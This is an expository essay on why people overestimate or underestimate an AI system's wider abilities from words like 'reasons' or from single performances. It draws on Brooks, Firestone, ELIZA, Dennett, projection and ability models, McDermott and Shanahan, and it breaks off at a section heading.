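# How people infer a machine's wider abilities from capability words and observed behaviour

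## What people infer when a machine is said to reason

People often judge what a machine can do from slight evidence, such as the word "reasons" in a news story or one hard task they saw it complete, and then expect it to manage tasks they haven't seen it do. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) imagined a person who looks at a photograph and reports that it shows people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone who hears the report assumes that the speaker also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether a three-month-old can play. Image-labelling programs of the time produced the same caption but could answer none of these questions, because all they did was label pictures.

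According to Brooks, people hear that a system has performed a task, work out what else a person who performed it could do, and then mistakenly assume that the system can do those things too. The inference about the person is usually sound, but extending it to the system requires a reason to think that the machine succeeded in the way a person would, and a caption doesn't provide one. Models that accept both pictures and text now answer questions like these easily, but someone who credited the 2017 program with knowing about Frisbees was still wrong about that program.

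Brooks argued from examples and from his own experience of debating the future of AI, and did not measure anyone's beliefs. In a later post, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he turned the observation into a law: people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and usually far too high. Examples alone cannot establish this empirical claim about human observers.

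### A word, a behaviour, a score

Three kinds of evidence lead people to conclude that a machine has wider abilities, and a news story can easily contain all three.

A capability term is a word for a mental ability, such as "reasons", "understands" or "knows", that a speaker applies to a machine. Brooks called many of these "suitcase words", a phrase he took from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, because people pack so many meanings into them. "Learning" covers getting the hang of chopsticks, picking up a tune and finding one's way around a new city, and Brooks thought it likely that people use different mechanisms for each. A research paper may report a program that does a small part of one of these things. The university's press office drops the qualification, headline writers keep the verb, and readers fill in the rest of its meaning from what they know about people. Brooks listed more than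 twenty verbs that researchers had used in this way, including "reason" and "understand". Drew McDermott had already criticised his colleagues in the field in the 1970s for the names they chose for their programs.

Brooks has since applied the argument to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. In the *Three Laws* post he argued that they do not reason at all because they do not do what people do when people reason. He also rejected the compromise that they reason "but differently", which he thinks leads to gross failures in predicting how well the technology will work. An experiment can settle whether the word "reasoning" makes people predict badly, but whether a process deserves the name depends partly on how one defines it. A system could solve a great many reasoning problems by a process quite unlike a person's.

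People can draw the same conclusion from behaviour alone, without any mental word. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A person who plays at that level can normally explain why one move is better than another, teach a beginner, and adjust if someone changes a rule. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, pointed out that chess programs could do little of this. They searched a tree of possible moves, and the best explanation they could give for a move was that it led to a part of the tree where the opponent had worse options. Spectators could misjudge such a machine just by watching it win and thinking about it as they would about a grandmaster.

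The remaining kind of evidence is a score on a test named after an ability. AI researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and many are named after reasoning, understanding or intelligence. A good score does not show that a test measures the ability in its name, which is the question of its construct validity. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) describes a 2003 program of fewer than 1,000 lines that Sanghi and Dowe wrote to take IQ tests. They had seen the kinds of question beforehand and programmed a routine for each. The program averaged 96 over twelve tests, close to the human average of 100. It scored above 100 on eight of them, but only 59 and 60 on two others. Sanghi and Dowe said it was not intelligent, yet someone who saw only its average IQ score would have pictured an ordinary person's range of abilities.

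A score of this sort combines a behaviour with a word, and the number makes the combination look like a measurement. Separating the two still matters for anyone who wants to know where a belief came from. Describing the same behaviour more plainly should lower people's expectations if the word is responsible for them, but will change little if the behaviour is.

### Performance and ability

Performance is what a system did on particular tasks under particular conditions. Ability is the lasting capacity that people take the performance to show, and that would also show on other tasks. Brooks and many others call it "competence". Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual do well across a range of information-processing tasks. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) treats abilities as dispositions to succeed that can show themselves in many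 ways. On either definition, people observe only some performances and infer the ability from them.

The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky introduced it in the 1960s, and developmental psychologists have used it heavily since. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied it to comparisons of people with machines. For Firestone, competence is a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and performance is how the system behaves when something prompts it to use that knowledge. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows how to conjugate the verb. Behaviour can fail to reflect knowledge because of limits on memory and attention or, in other creatures, on motor control or the shape of the vocal tract.

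Psychologists have learned to test whether a failure reflects a missing ability or only an obstacle to showing it. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect the floating objects to fall and merely lack the motor control to act on that expectation. Removing an obstacle can also confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Because signing doesn't require speech, Firestone argues, it is safer to conclude that the ability for language is missing.

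Firestone and Brooks use the word "competence" somewhat differently. Brooks is concerned with how many neighbouring tasks a system could do, and Firestone with what underlies its behaviour on a single task. The two questions are connected in practice because when people expect a system to succeed at a new task, they usually do so because of what they believe produced its success on the old one. The Frisbee program and the person based the same answer on very different knowledge, and the difference became apparent as soon as someone asked a second question.

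### Why the inference works for people

Judging a person's wider abilities from one performance is an everyday skill. Brooks gives several examples. A stranger who gives clear directions in a foreign city is worth asking how to pay on the bus. A teenager who gets a games console onto the household wifi can probably do the same for a tablet. People also infer a lack of ability from a mistake. If a hardware store employee sends a customer to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, the customer will ask somebody else next time.

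Psychological research supports such guesses. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different, so nearly all correlations between tests are positive. This pattern is called the positive manifold. Hernández-Orallo describes one influential account of it, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has many narrow abilities, the middle has a smaller set of broad ones such as visual processing and short-term memory, and the top has a general factor, *g*, that contributes to all of them.

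A little arithmetic shows how much the pattern justifies. Take two tests that correlate at 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, and put both on the usual IQ scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If *z* is a person's distance from the mean in standard deviations, the best linear prediction for the second test is

*z*₂ = 0.5 × *z*₁.

Someone who scores 115 on the first test has *z*₁ = 1, so the prediction for the second is half a standard deviation above the mean, or 107.5. This is better than guessing 100 for everybody but well below 115, so even among people, one strong performance supports only a moderate rise in expectations elsewhere. Researchers have since built a formal model, the human generalisation function, of how observers actually revise their expectations.

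The inference in the Frisbee case has a more basic source than the positive manifold, because people learn the word, the shape and the rough rules together, often by playing. Nearly every adult who can name the game knows that a Frisbee is round, so there is almost no variation between people for a correlation to capture. An observer who hears someone use the word therefore has excellent grounds for assuming that the person knows the rest.

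Neither ground automatically applies to machines. A correlation between tests describes how members of one population differ from each other, and a century of mental testing has studied humans. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of choice reaction time, the speed with which someone picks the right response to a signal. It correlates with intelligence in people, but nobody would expect a fast processor to be intelligent for that reason. Machines might have a positive manifold of their own, and researchers have looked for one, but its existence in people is not evidence either way. Machines also may not learn together the things that people learn together. For example, a program that learns from captioned photographs may learn the word for a game without learning about the game itself.

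### ELIZA

Long before language models, people inferred wider abilities from a very simple program. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. It held typed conversations, most famously in the role of a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method in *ELIZA*. The program searched each sentence for keywords. A keyword triggered a rule that cut the sentence into parts, and a second rule fitted some of those parts into a ready-made reply. If a user typed "I am very unhappy these days", the program could ask "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" It needed to recognise only the words "I am", so it would have asked the same question about whatever followed them, even if the result made no sense.

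Making ELIZA a therapist was shrewd, because people assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient does not conclude that the therapist has never heard of them. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so credited the program with knowledge it lacked. Some were very hard to convince that it was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that others wanted privacy with it. Weizenbaum hoped that publishing ELIZA's workings would prompt a re-evaluation of the program, and remarked that "few programs ever needed it more".

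The ELIZA effect occurs when users read more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, class it as a form of anthropomorphism, which means crediting something non-human with human traits or mental states. Anthropomorphism covers more than inferring one ability from another. A user may feel that a chatbot cares about her and have no view on whether it can do algebra. Conversely, an engineer may expect a program that writes good code to write good contracts, without supposing that it has a mind.

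ELIZA is also an imperfect guide to present systems. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whose view Freire and colleagues discuss, hold that people soon lose the impression of a real speaker when talking to ELIZA but keep it when talking to a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better conversation does not show the impression to be correct, and may only strengthen the ELIZA effect. These points can both be true. ELIZA lacked almost every ability that users read into it, whereas a language model can do many of the things its fluency leads people to expect. An observer who generalises from that fluency will therefore sometimes be right, and only measurement can show how often.

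### Crediting too much and crediting too little

Brooks and Weizenbaum worried about people who credit machines with too much. The opposite error is to see a machine fail and conclude that it lacks an ability it has. The customer's reasoning in the hardware store leads directly to this error if the employee is a machine. Firestone mentions programs that easily solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail at a kindergarten sum, adding seven ones. In a student, that failure would be close to proof that somebody else had done the college problems, but the programs had solved them themselves.

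Machines sometimes fail because of how they are tested. Image-recognition networks confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, and commentators took this as a sign that machine vision was deeply alien. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer that the picture showed nothing in particular. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same pictures and a similarly restricted choice, their answers matched the networks' more often than chance. Other failures occur even when the test is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial, and all nine performed at or near chance. Firestone could find no handicap in the set-up that would excuse them, so it would have been a mistake to give these networks the benefit of the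 doubt.

Language models raise the same difficulty. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Milliere and Rathkopf (2026) apply the distinction between performance and competence to these models in order to compare them fairly with human thought. People also undervalue non-human performance when they score it against an inflated picture of what humans can do, a habit that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". For example, a critic who faults a program for an inconsistent argument may be holding it to a standard of consistency that few people meet.

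The same habit of generalising can lead people to overrate a machine or to underrate it, so a list of embarrassing failures or surprising successes cannot show whether the public overrates machines in general. To find out, researchers have to compare what people expect of a system with what it then does.

The evidence therefore has to address several questions that essays like Brooks's tend to treat as one. When people believe a machine has one ability, do they infer that it has others, and as widely as they would for a person? Do words such as "reasons" cause this inference, or would people reach the same belief from the machine's behaviour alone? And is the inference mistaken, given which abilities occur together in actual machines?

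## Why people generalise from one ability to others

People usually have good reason to expect someone who has shown one ability to have others, but this does not explain why they expect the same of something they know is a machine. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have proposed explanations that are compatible with each other but lead to different predictions about when people will generalise most and which mistakes they will make.

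### Treating a machine as a rational agent

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does in a modest way when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to. Almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

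The intentional stance saves a great deal of work because it requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Someone playing against a chess computer cannot trace its calculations during the game, but can expect it not to take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. Dennett thought that people use this strategy all the time, and that it works on most mammals, some artefacts and, at least a little, even lightning. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he called anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts well an intentional system, "whatever its innards". An engineer can understand a simple thermostat without talking about its beliefs, but Dennett allowed that even the cleverest engineers may be unable to avoid such talk with more complex systems.

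The intentional stance encourages generalisation because people who adopt it follow Dennett's basic rule of attributing to a system the beliefs it ought to have. They assume that anyone who has spent enough time around a thing knows all the relevant facts about it, and they need a very good explanation before they will accept otherwise. For example, if a man watched someone load a gun, people won't believe him when he says he didn't know it was loaded. People treat rationality in the same way. They start by assuming an ideal agent that draws every implication of its beliefs and never contradicts itself, then revise downward as circumstances require.

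An observer who follows these rules credits a system with a lot at first and withdraws that credit only when its behaviour requires it. Brooks's image-labelling program had processed many photographs of Frisbee games, so an observer applying the rule about exposure would wrongly assume it knew that a Frisbee is round. Dennett's rules make such mistakes likely, though he was not writing about them. The rules also suggest that the mistakes will last, since most people see only a few of a machine's performances and have few occasions to revise their view.

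Dennett did not think that attributing beliefs to something is justified whenever it yields a correct prediction. One could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Everybody already knew it would stay put, so the description adds no predictive power. In the harder case of a thermostat, Dennett objected that saying it believes the room is too cold credits it with too much, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to other devices.

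The richer description would fit the thermostat only if it had many more connections to the world. Dennett imagined giving it an eye that could recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of choosing and buying the boiler's fuel. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything else, and make it more reasonable to say that its internal states were about heat. On this view, varied successes matter much more than a single impressive one, which a mechanism with no grasp of the subject could produce.

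Language may be the strongest prompt to adopt the stance. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) argues that for most of history open-ended, responsive language came overwhelmingly from humans, so people plausibly learned to treat a fluent reply as a sign of a mind. Language models trigger the same habit, although similar sentences do not show that similar thinking produced them. Capraro presents this mechanism as plausible but does not test it. If he is right, people who find that a model chats well should expect more of it even on subjects they never discussed with it.

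### When people think of a machine in human terms

The intentional stance does not explain why the same driver treats a car like a person one day and like a machine the next. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that this variation depends on one cognitive factor and two motives.

The theory's cognitive factor is called elicited agent knowledge. People have to guess at the inner workings of any agent they meet. According to Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, the theory treats this guessing as induction from what people know best, which is their own experience of being human and what they have learned about other humans. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* describes this self-knowledge as rich, early to form and readily accessible, which makes it the default for reasoning about a less familiar agent. A humanlike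 shape, voice or gesture brings it to mind even more easily.

The first motive, effectance, is the desire to understand and control one's surroundings. Epley illustrates it with a car in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. A driver has nothing to explain when her car starts, but when it doesn't, she gets angry at it as though it had a mind. In one study by Epley and others, people were more likely to attribute human qualities to products that behaved unpredictably. The second motive is the desire for company. In another study, lonelier participants were more likely to give human traits to objects such as Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner.

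An experiment with a driving simulator comes closer to judgements of ability. Some participants drove, some rode in a silent self-driving car, and others rode in a self-driving car called Iris, which spoke in a soothing female voice. The Iris group rated their car as more intelligent and trustworthy than the other two groups rated theirs. But Iris also told riders what was happening, for instance that another car had turned into the lane and that Iris was going to slow down. Some of the difference may therefore come from what riders learned about the car's driving, and not only from its name and voice.

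According to the three-factor theory, people should draw more generous conclusions from the same performance if the machine talks, has a name or behaves erratically, or if they are lonely. The theory is less helpful for predicting which abilities people will infer, because it concerns human characteristics in general, including motives and emotions. For example, a person could decide that a car is considerate without forming any view of how well it parks. Predicting whether someone who sees a machine do algebra will expect it to do geometry requires a model of how people relate tasks to abilities.

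### Falling back on other people when prediction is hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer a model of how people predict what AI can do. They note that language models have so many uses that even experts struggle to predict where they will succeed, and that most users know little about the technology. They suggest that people with limited time and knowledge default to what they would predict about another human. The result is human projection, the assumption that tasks that are easy, hard or similar for people are also easy, hard or similar for a machine.

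People can project in this way without being lonely or believing that the machine has a mind. An engineer who thinks of a language model as ordinary software may still assume that long division is harder for it than addition, because her only scale of difficulty is what people find difficult. People can also do this to each other. A native speaker may take a foreigner's basic grammar mistake as evidence of poor education, although the mistake is basic only for someone who grew up with the language.

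Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × machine difficulty.

The weight *λ* is the degree of projection and lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that 80% of people get a question wrong, that a machine gets it wrong 20% of the time, and that *λ* is 0.75. The observer will judge the question's difficulty for the machine to be 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65, which is much closer to the human figure of 80 than to the machine's true figure of 20.

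The formula follows from a simple account of judgement under uncertainty. The observer combines a vague impression of how hard the task is for the machine with a starting assumption centred on how hard it is for people. The vaguer the impression, the more the observer relies on the starting assumption. Projection should therefore weaken as people gain reliable information about a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux also expect it to be stronger when the machine is designed to resemble a person, which agrees with the three-factor theory.

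### The ability model

An observer uses projection to judge how hard each task should be for the machine. The observer also needs a rule for predicting one performance from another, which Dreyfuss and Raux call the ability model. They took its principles from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates students' proficiency from their answers to questions of varying difficulty and is used in most modern standardised tests.

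In the model, the observer assumes that an agent has one level of ability within a domain such as mathematics, and that each task has one level of difficulty. Let *p* be the chance of success. The model then makes three assumptions:

1. *p* never falls as ability rises.
2. *p* never rises as difficulty rises.
3. Successes on harder tasks are better evidence of high ability, and failures on easier tasks are better evidence of low ability.

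The third assumption is a condition on ratios. For successes, the strong agent's relative advantage has to be at least as large on hard tasks as on easy ones:

*p*(strong, hard) / *p*(weak, hard) ≥ *p*(strong, easy) / *p*(weak, easy).

For failures, with *q* = 1 − *p*, the strong agent's failure rate has to be smallest relative to the weak agent's on the easy task:

*q*(strong, easy) / *q*(weak, easy) ≤ *q*(strong, hard) / *q*(weak, hard).

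Dreyfuss and Raux print this second inequality the other way round in the February 2025 version of their paper. But their predictions require the direction given here, and the logistic curves of item response theory satisfy it.

The reasoning is familiar from school. Nearly everyone can answer the easy questions, so a right answer hardly distinguishes a strong student from a weak one, but a wrong answer is evidence of a weak student because strong students seldom give one. On hard questions, a right answer is more informative than a wrong one, because weak students rarely get them right and even strong students sometimes get them wrong.

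An example with invented numbers shows the size of these effects. Half of all agents are strong and succeed on 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. The other half are weak and succeed on 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. An observer who does not know which kind of agent she is watching starts with a 50% chance that it is strong, or odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the odds by how much likelier a strong agent was to do what she saw:

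new odds = old odds × (chance for a strong agent / chance for a weak agent).

After a success on a hard task, the ratio is 70/20, so the odds become 3.5 to 1 and the chance that the agent is strong rises to 3.5/4.5, or 78%. A success on an easy task gives a ratio of only 95/70, which raises the chance to 58%. A failure on a hard task gives 30/80 and lowers the chance to 27%, and a failure on an easy task gives 5/30 and lowers it to 14%.

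The observer predicts the agent's chance of success on a new hard task by averaging the success rates of strong and weak agents, weighted by how likely the agent now is to be each kind. After a success on a hard task, the forecast is 0.78 × 70% + 0.22 × 20%, or about 59%. The same calculation gives the other forecasts.

| What the observer saw | Chance that the agent is strong | Forecast for a new hard task | Forecast for a new easy task |
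|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 45% | 83% |
| Hard success | 78% | 59% | 89% |
| Easy success | 58% | 49% | 84% |
| Hard failure | 27% | 34% | 77% |
| Easy failure | 14% | 27% | 74% |

Failing one easy task lowers the forecast for a hard task by 18 percentage points, while succeeding at one raises it by only 4. If the assumptions hold, the evidence supports these forecasts, so the observer is not being unfair or jumping to conclusions.

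Dreyfuss and Raux combined the ability model with projection to derive two predictions about how people judge AI. Before seeing any results, people should expect a machine to do worse on tasks that humans find harder. After seeing a result, they should raise their expectations more if the machine succeeded on a harder task, and lower them more if it failed on an easier one. Their experiments with people who forecast ChatGPT's answers to mathematics questions supported both predictions.

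### When human difficulty is a poor guide

This inference goes wrong when the machine's success doesn't depend on what people find hard. Suppose that half of all machines are strong and half weak, but that a strong machine succeeds on 82.5% of tasks and a weak one on 45% (the averages of the earlier figures), however hard the tasks are for humans. Any success should raise the chance that the machine is strong to 65%, and any failure should lower it to 24%. The correct forecast for success on a new task, easy or hard, is 69% after a success and 54% after a failure.

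An observer who keeps using the table will underestimate the machine in some cases and overestimate it in others. After watching it fail at something easy, she gives it a 27% chance of succeeding at a hard task, half the correct figure. After watching it succeed at something hard, she gives it an 89% chance of succeeding at an easy task, though it will fail nearly one time in three. She may therefore avoid giving the machine hard tasks it could do, and give it easy tasks it will get wrong.

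At least one real system behaved much like this. In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. It answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average adult in their sample, and it failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty. The result shows that a machine can beat people on average even when its mistakes are unrelated to how hard people find the questions, though Dreyfuss and Raux do not treat this result from an old model as a general law.

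The assumption of a single ability can also fail. If a machine had one general level of mathematical ability but did not find the same questions hard as people do, an observer could in principle learn the machine's scale of difficulty and keep using the ability model. But if the machine were strong at algebra and weak at geometry for unrelated reasons, learning that scale would not help, because success at one would be little evidence of ability at the other. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that their model implies a consistent ranking of agents across all tasks in a domain, which may not exist if different agents excel at different things.

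People nevertheless seem to assume something close to a single ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) used item response theory to analyse what participants believed about themselves, other people and AI agents. Participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary, and they never fully learned where the agents were strong and where they were weak. This fits the stance Dennett described, in which people start with a generous picture and revise it, but it suggests that they revise their estimate of an agent's overall ability more readily than their beliefs about how its abilities differ.

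More experience may not fix the problem if people interpret it through the wrong model. Dreyfuss and Raux consider an employer who can give each of two tasks, one easy for humans and one hard, to a person or an AI system. The most profitable choice might be to use the AI only for the hard task. They prove that an employer who assumes that AI finds the same tasks hard as humans do never settles on that choice. Once she sees the AI do better than people at one task, she concludes that it has more ability and must therefore be better at the other task too. She ends up using the AI for both tasks or for neither.

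The proof relies on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the employer makes the best choices she can given her beliefs, and her beliefs fit the results of those choices as well as her mistaken model allows. She takes the evidence into account, but no amount of it will lead her to a conclusion that her model has ruled out.

### How automatic the inference is

In a well-known theory of human-computer interaction, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that the brain responds to social behaviour automatically, even when it comes from a computer, because for most of human evolution only living creatures, mainly other humans, behaved socially. They expected this response from everyone, whatever their age or experience. Their theory is close to the claim that people treat every machine as a person, which does not follow from the explanations above.

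One of the theory's founding experiments, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to answer more kindly when the person they are judging asks the question, and the students did the same for the machine. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the study's index when they used the computer that had taught them and 4.5 when they used the other one, though each group had only ten students.

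Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants and found no difference between the groups, which both gave an average of 5.7. She suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new to them and stop once it becomes familiar, and that the same may happen with chatbots and robots. Alternatively, participants today may assume that all computers share data, in which case they might have been equally polite on both machines.

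The replication is evidence against a fixed, automatic response, but not against the three-factor theory, which was meant to explain why people see human qualities in some machines and not in others. It is also little evidence against human projection, because someone can easily be polite to a computer without assuming that sums people find hard are hard for it too. A desktop computer running a fixed script is a poor stand-in for a language model, which gives people far more reason to think of a human speaker.

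Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people project their own understanding onto other humans more than onto algorithms. Dreyfuss and Raux's results are consistent with this. As tasks got harder for humans, participants' forecasts of success fell only about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. But even this weaker projection will distort forecasts if human difficulty is unrelated to the machine's success.

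People can also see that a system does several things without judging it to be more intelligent. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccination. The assistant only summarised the post for some participants, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Participants who saw all three functions rated the assistant as more versatile but did not reliably rate it as more intelligent. Adding a short explanation of its output also made no reliable difference to perceived intelligence.

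Participants who considered the assistant more versatile tended to consider it more intelligent, and those who considered it more intelligent tended to see it as more like a person. Because Mao and colleagues measured all of these opinions in one survey, they could not tell which opinions influenced the others. The effect on perceived intelligence may have been weak because the encounter was brief and participants had little chance to test what the assistant could do. The ability model would also predict a weak effect, because most people can summarise a post or name its topic, and success at tasks like these should do little to raise an observer's estimate of an agent's ability.

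## Mental words in writing about AI

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues were naming parts of their programs after abilities the programs did not have. Paine's (2009) blog post *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, named after McDermott's essay, explains that McDermott ridiculed three common mistakes and admitted to making them himself. One was the "wishful mnemonic". Programmers label pieces of code as reminders of what each piece is for, but a wishful label describes what the programmer would like the code to do.

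McDermott imagined a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. The loop would run the same way under any other name, so the name affects only the people who read it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's objection that the researcher is begging the question, since the name assumes what he is supposed to show, that the program understands something. "He may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself," McDermott wrote. He advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

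McDermott did not claim that this was impossible. He put the burden of proof on the person who uses the word. Because he asked only for "some part of understanding", a program could qualify for the word in one respect but not in others.

### The renaming test

*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same problem, discusses another of McDermott's examples. Programmers of the time stored knowledge in semantic networks, in which labelled points stand for concepts and labelled links for the relations between them. To record that happiness is a state of mind, a programmer joined the point HAPPINESS to the point STATE-OF-MIND with a link called IS-A. McDermott suggested replacing STATE-OF-MIND with G1073, a meaningless symbol of the kind computers generate automatically, and told the programmer to "see if he still admires his system".

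The network now records that happiness is a G1073. The program can still do everything it could do before, which is to report that one label is linked to another. An English speaker reading the original network would have thought of much more, for instance that happiness is pleasant and often follows good news. All of that knowledge came from the reader, as did the rules of Frisbee in Brooks's photo caption example.

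The same test works on a modern phrase such as "reasoning model". Developers use it for a language model that writes intermediate text before it gives a final answer, and they usually train it on problems whose answers a computer can check. If they called it a G0034 model instead, people would still know that G0034 models write a long passage first and solve more mathematics and programming problems than models that answer at once. But the name would no longer suggest that the passage records how the model reached its answer, or that a model good at geometry can also weigh the evidence in a legal dispute. Both claims may be true, but people would have to test them.

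In 1976, renaming STATE-OF-MIND left almost nothing to admire, because the programmer had implemented nothing that the label described. A reasoning model, by contrast, still has a long record of solved problems after it is renamed, and that record may be good evidence that the model does implement some part of reasoning. The renaming test therefore separates what people have seen a system do from what they assumed when they heard its name, but it cannot show that a mental word is false.

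### From labels in code to public statements

Few outsiders saw the labels McDermott complained about, but Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied his phrase to the public vocabulary of AI, including benchmark names. An IBM executive had said that its Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and IBM's website said that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages". David Silver, who led the research on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, said that in one match AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end.

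*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which Mitchell explained how such words mislead. People describe a program that extracts information from texts as "reading" them, then assume without looking closely that it does something very like human reading. Mitchell considers thinking in analogies natural and even central to intelligence, but she objects to inferring the program's abilities from the analogy.

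Her discussion of "learning" shows how a word can suggest wider abilities. A person who has learned something can normally use it in new circumstances, so anyone who hears that a machine has learned a task will expect it to cope with variations. In 2021 machines often could not, and the subfield of transfer learning was trying to solve this problem. But Shanahan (2022) observed in *Talking About Large Language Models* that developers could already use language models to summarise articles, translate and solve logic puzzles without training them again for each task. The expectation was therefore a poor guide to most earlier systems, though it is more accurate for language models.

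Researchers can reply that these words are only shorthand. DeepMind's scientists knew that AlphaGo had no human-like idea of winning. Mitchell granted this but argued that the shorthand can still mislead journalists and the public, and can unconsciously affect how experts think about their own systems. Her evidence is quotations and headlines, which show that people talk this way, but not that anyone who read that Watson "understands" seven languages formed a false belief, or would have formed a more accurate one if IBM had written "processes" instead.

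### Knowing, believing and reasoning

Murray Shanahan, who works on AI at Imperial College London, considered the words one at a time and did not treat them all alike. His argument starts from a language model's basic task, which is to estimate what is likely to come next in a text. If a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model supplies "Neil Armstrong". In Shanahan's view, the user has in an important sense asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given everything people have written. The model uses the same method to complete "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" and a sentence about Frodo Baggins's return home with "the Shire", even though to the user the Moon landing is fact and the Shire is fiction.

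Shanahan compared a person, Bob, with a simple chatbot. Both tell Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda, so she may say that both of them knew it. But Bob also knows that Alice is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he can look at a map if he is unsure. None of this was true of the chatbot, so Shanahan concluded that it did not "really" know where Burundi was, although Alice could harmlessly say that it did in conversation. People also say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, but everybody understands this as a turn of phrase, and nobody tells the phone to try harder. Shanahan worried that language models behave so much like people that users forget they are speaking loosely.

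He found "reasons" harder to dismiss, because logic does not depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and one can work this out without knowing what a squirgle is. A system's lack of contact with the world may therefore be a good objection to saying that it knows where Burundi is, but not to saying that it reasons.

Shanahan still doubted that people could fully trust a language model's reasoning. People can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, because its computation follows the structure of a valid argument. A language model imitates arguments in its training text and instructions. Its conclusions are often right, but nothing in this method guarantees that each step is valid. To trust the model fully, researchers would have to examine its internal workings and find a mechanism that follows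 the logic. Until then, he advised discretion in using the word "reason" for what language models do.

On this account, the word "reasons" could apply to a system even if the word "knows" does not. But a person who reasons well about a subject almost always knows something about it, so someone who hears that a model reasons about medicine will probably assume that the model knows something about medicine too.

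In a short note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) corrected some readers who had taken him to mean that language models merely predict words and so can never have beliefs. He explained that he was giving advice about how to use words, not a theory of what models are. When he writes that a model does not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for the model, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing.

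He also described a series of systems for which "belief" becomes steadily more appropriate. It starts with the bare model, which does nothing until someone builds it into a product, followed by chatbots, models that accept pictures, and systems that can fetch web pages or run code. The series ends with robots that could go and see whether a particular pot is full of water. AI agents that search the web and run programs are now common, and by Shanahan's standard "belief" fits them better than it fitted the chatbot Alice consulted.

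### Calling a model's intermediate text "thinking"

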